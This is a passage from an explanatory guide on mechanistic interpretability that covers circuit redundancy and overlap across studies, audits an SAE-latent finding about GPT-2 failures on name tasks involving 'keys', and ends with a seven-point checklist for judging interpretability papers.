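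Different circuits may also be different parts of one mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models on a copying task, using common tokens in some runs and rare ones in others. The circuits looked specialised, but connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits accounted for at least 99% of their performance. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers ran them on small networks trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests distinguished the two rules.

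A reader should look for transfer tests, in which researchers try each of two circuits on the other's inputs. These tests can reveal real differences within what seems to be a single task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task and found that both circuits worked on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. Unrelated tasks are also a useful control. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), ablating one task's circuit of attention heads and MLPs damaged performance on an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit. Such a circuit may be necessary for its task without explaining anything specific to it.

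The phrase "the circuit" implies that no other circuit does as well, or that any others that do contain the same mechanism. Unless the researchers looked for alternatives, it is safer to read the phrase as "a circuit that passed these tests". Most of these studies use attention heads and MLPs as units, so their figures don't apply directly to circuits of sparse latents, but redundancy would cause the same problem there.

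Results also depend on how a circuit is tested. Some researchers define a circuit as a list of particular connections but, when testing it, keep every outgoing connection of each component involved. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this can raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. Stricter requirements can also reduce the number of alternative circuits. When Chen and colleagues used another search method and required circuits to match GPT-2's probabilities for all tokens, instead of just choosing the right name, the lowest overlap between runs rose from 6% to 34%.

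Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, recommend repeating the circuit search on at least 100 resampled sets of prompts and reporting the average overlap between the resulting circuits. Overlap is the number of connections two circuits share, divided by the number found in either. They tentatively suggest 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable, but the average in their experiments was 0.56. They caution that low overlap doesn't prove that several circuits are equally valid, since some of the differences between circuits may be noise that a better method would remove.

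### Auditing a result about failures in GPT-2

In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) published an appealing result together with the tests that undermined it. They ran GPT-2 small on 300 sentences of the John and Mary type, and it gave the expected name 79.7% of the time. They then searched a public SAE with 24,576 latents for any whose average activity differed between failures and successes. After they corrected for testing so many latents, 146 still qualified.

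The strongest of these, feature 17,491, had an average activity of 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes. Its automatic label was about cryptographic keys, and it was active almost only when the object was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of the 45 sentences with keys but on only 19 of the other 255. The researchers first thought that the word activated a concept from encryption, which then interfered with GPT-2's choice of name.

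The behavioural finding held across five sets of sentences generated from different random seeds, with GPT-2 failing on 75% to 93% of the sentences with keys. But the scoring counts any first word other than the expected name as a failure, so in many of these cases GPT-2 may have continued "gave the keys to" with "the" rather than the wrong name. Comparing the model's scores for the two names would show whether it had confused them.

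The label "cryptographic keys" is only partly accurate. It had an average score of 96 out of 100, but the latent was strongly active on sentences where one person hands ordinary keys to another. "Keys" would fit these sentences better. Texts about house keys would have been a good test of the original label because they are close to its meaning without matching it.

The proposed mechanism fails its most direct test. The researchers removed the latent's contribution at every position and left the rest of the activation unchanged, including the reconstruction error. If the latent had caused the failures, accuracy on the sentences with keys should have risen, but it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. This rules out the simplest account, but the word "keys" could still cause the failures through other latents or earlier layers that carry the same information.

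The ranking of latents supports the same conclusion. Latent 17,491 ranked first in only one of the five runs, and three other latents ranked first in the other four. Those three were nearly as strongly associated with failure in the original run, so several latents probably respond to the same sentences and small differences decide which ranks first. The runs show that which latent ranks first depends on the sample of sentences, but because all five used the same SAE, they don't test whether another SAE would contain these latents. The study also provides no evidence that latent 17,491 is one of GPT-2's true features.

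The SAE also gave no real advantage in predicting failures. A plain classifier on the raw activations had an AUROC of 0.929, and one using the 100 SAE latents with the largest differences had 0.927. The researchers ranked those latents on all 300 sentences, including the ones used to test the classifier, so the SAE's score may be slightly inflated.

An even simpler baseline is to predict failure whenever the sentence contains the word "keys". This catches 42 of the 61 failures and wrongly flags 3 of the 239 successes, so its AUROC is

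$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{42}{61} + \frac{236}{239}\right) \approx 0.84.$$

Latent 17,491 scored 0.839 by itself, so it predicted no better than a search for one word. The SAE did lead the researchers to a pattern they hadn't planned to look for, which is a modest success, but a simple count of failures for each object would also have revealed it.

### A checklist for reading a paper

A claim about how the model works needs all seven checks, while a claim that a latent detects something depends mostly on the first four.

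1. Look for a strong baseline, such as a plain classifier, a prompt or a word search, with the same data and as much tuning. Without one, a sparse method can get credit for an easy task.
2. Look for a random control, in which the researchers repeat the analysis on a randomised model or dictionary. This exposes results that the method would produce even if the model had learned nothing.
3. Check that the result holds across repeated seeds, both for the sample of texts and for training the dictionary. A single run can turn a near-tie or a lucky draw into a headline.
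4. Check for held-out examples and hard negatives. New examples expose overfitting, and near misses expose labels that are too broad or that name the wrong concept.
5. If the researchers edited a latent, check that they kept the reconstruction error, and that random edits of the same size had less effect. Otherwise the change in behaviour may come from lost information or from disturbing the model in general.
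6. Look for a prediction about a different kind of input, made before the test. This catches explanations that fit only the original prompts, such as a jailbreak detector that fails on new jailbreaks.
7. Look for confirmation by a different method, such as ablating neurons to check a circuit built from transcoders. This can catch errors that come from the method itself, such as a step that a cross-layer transcoder skipped.
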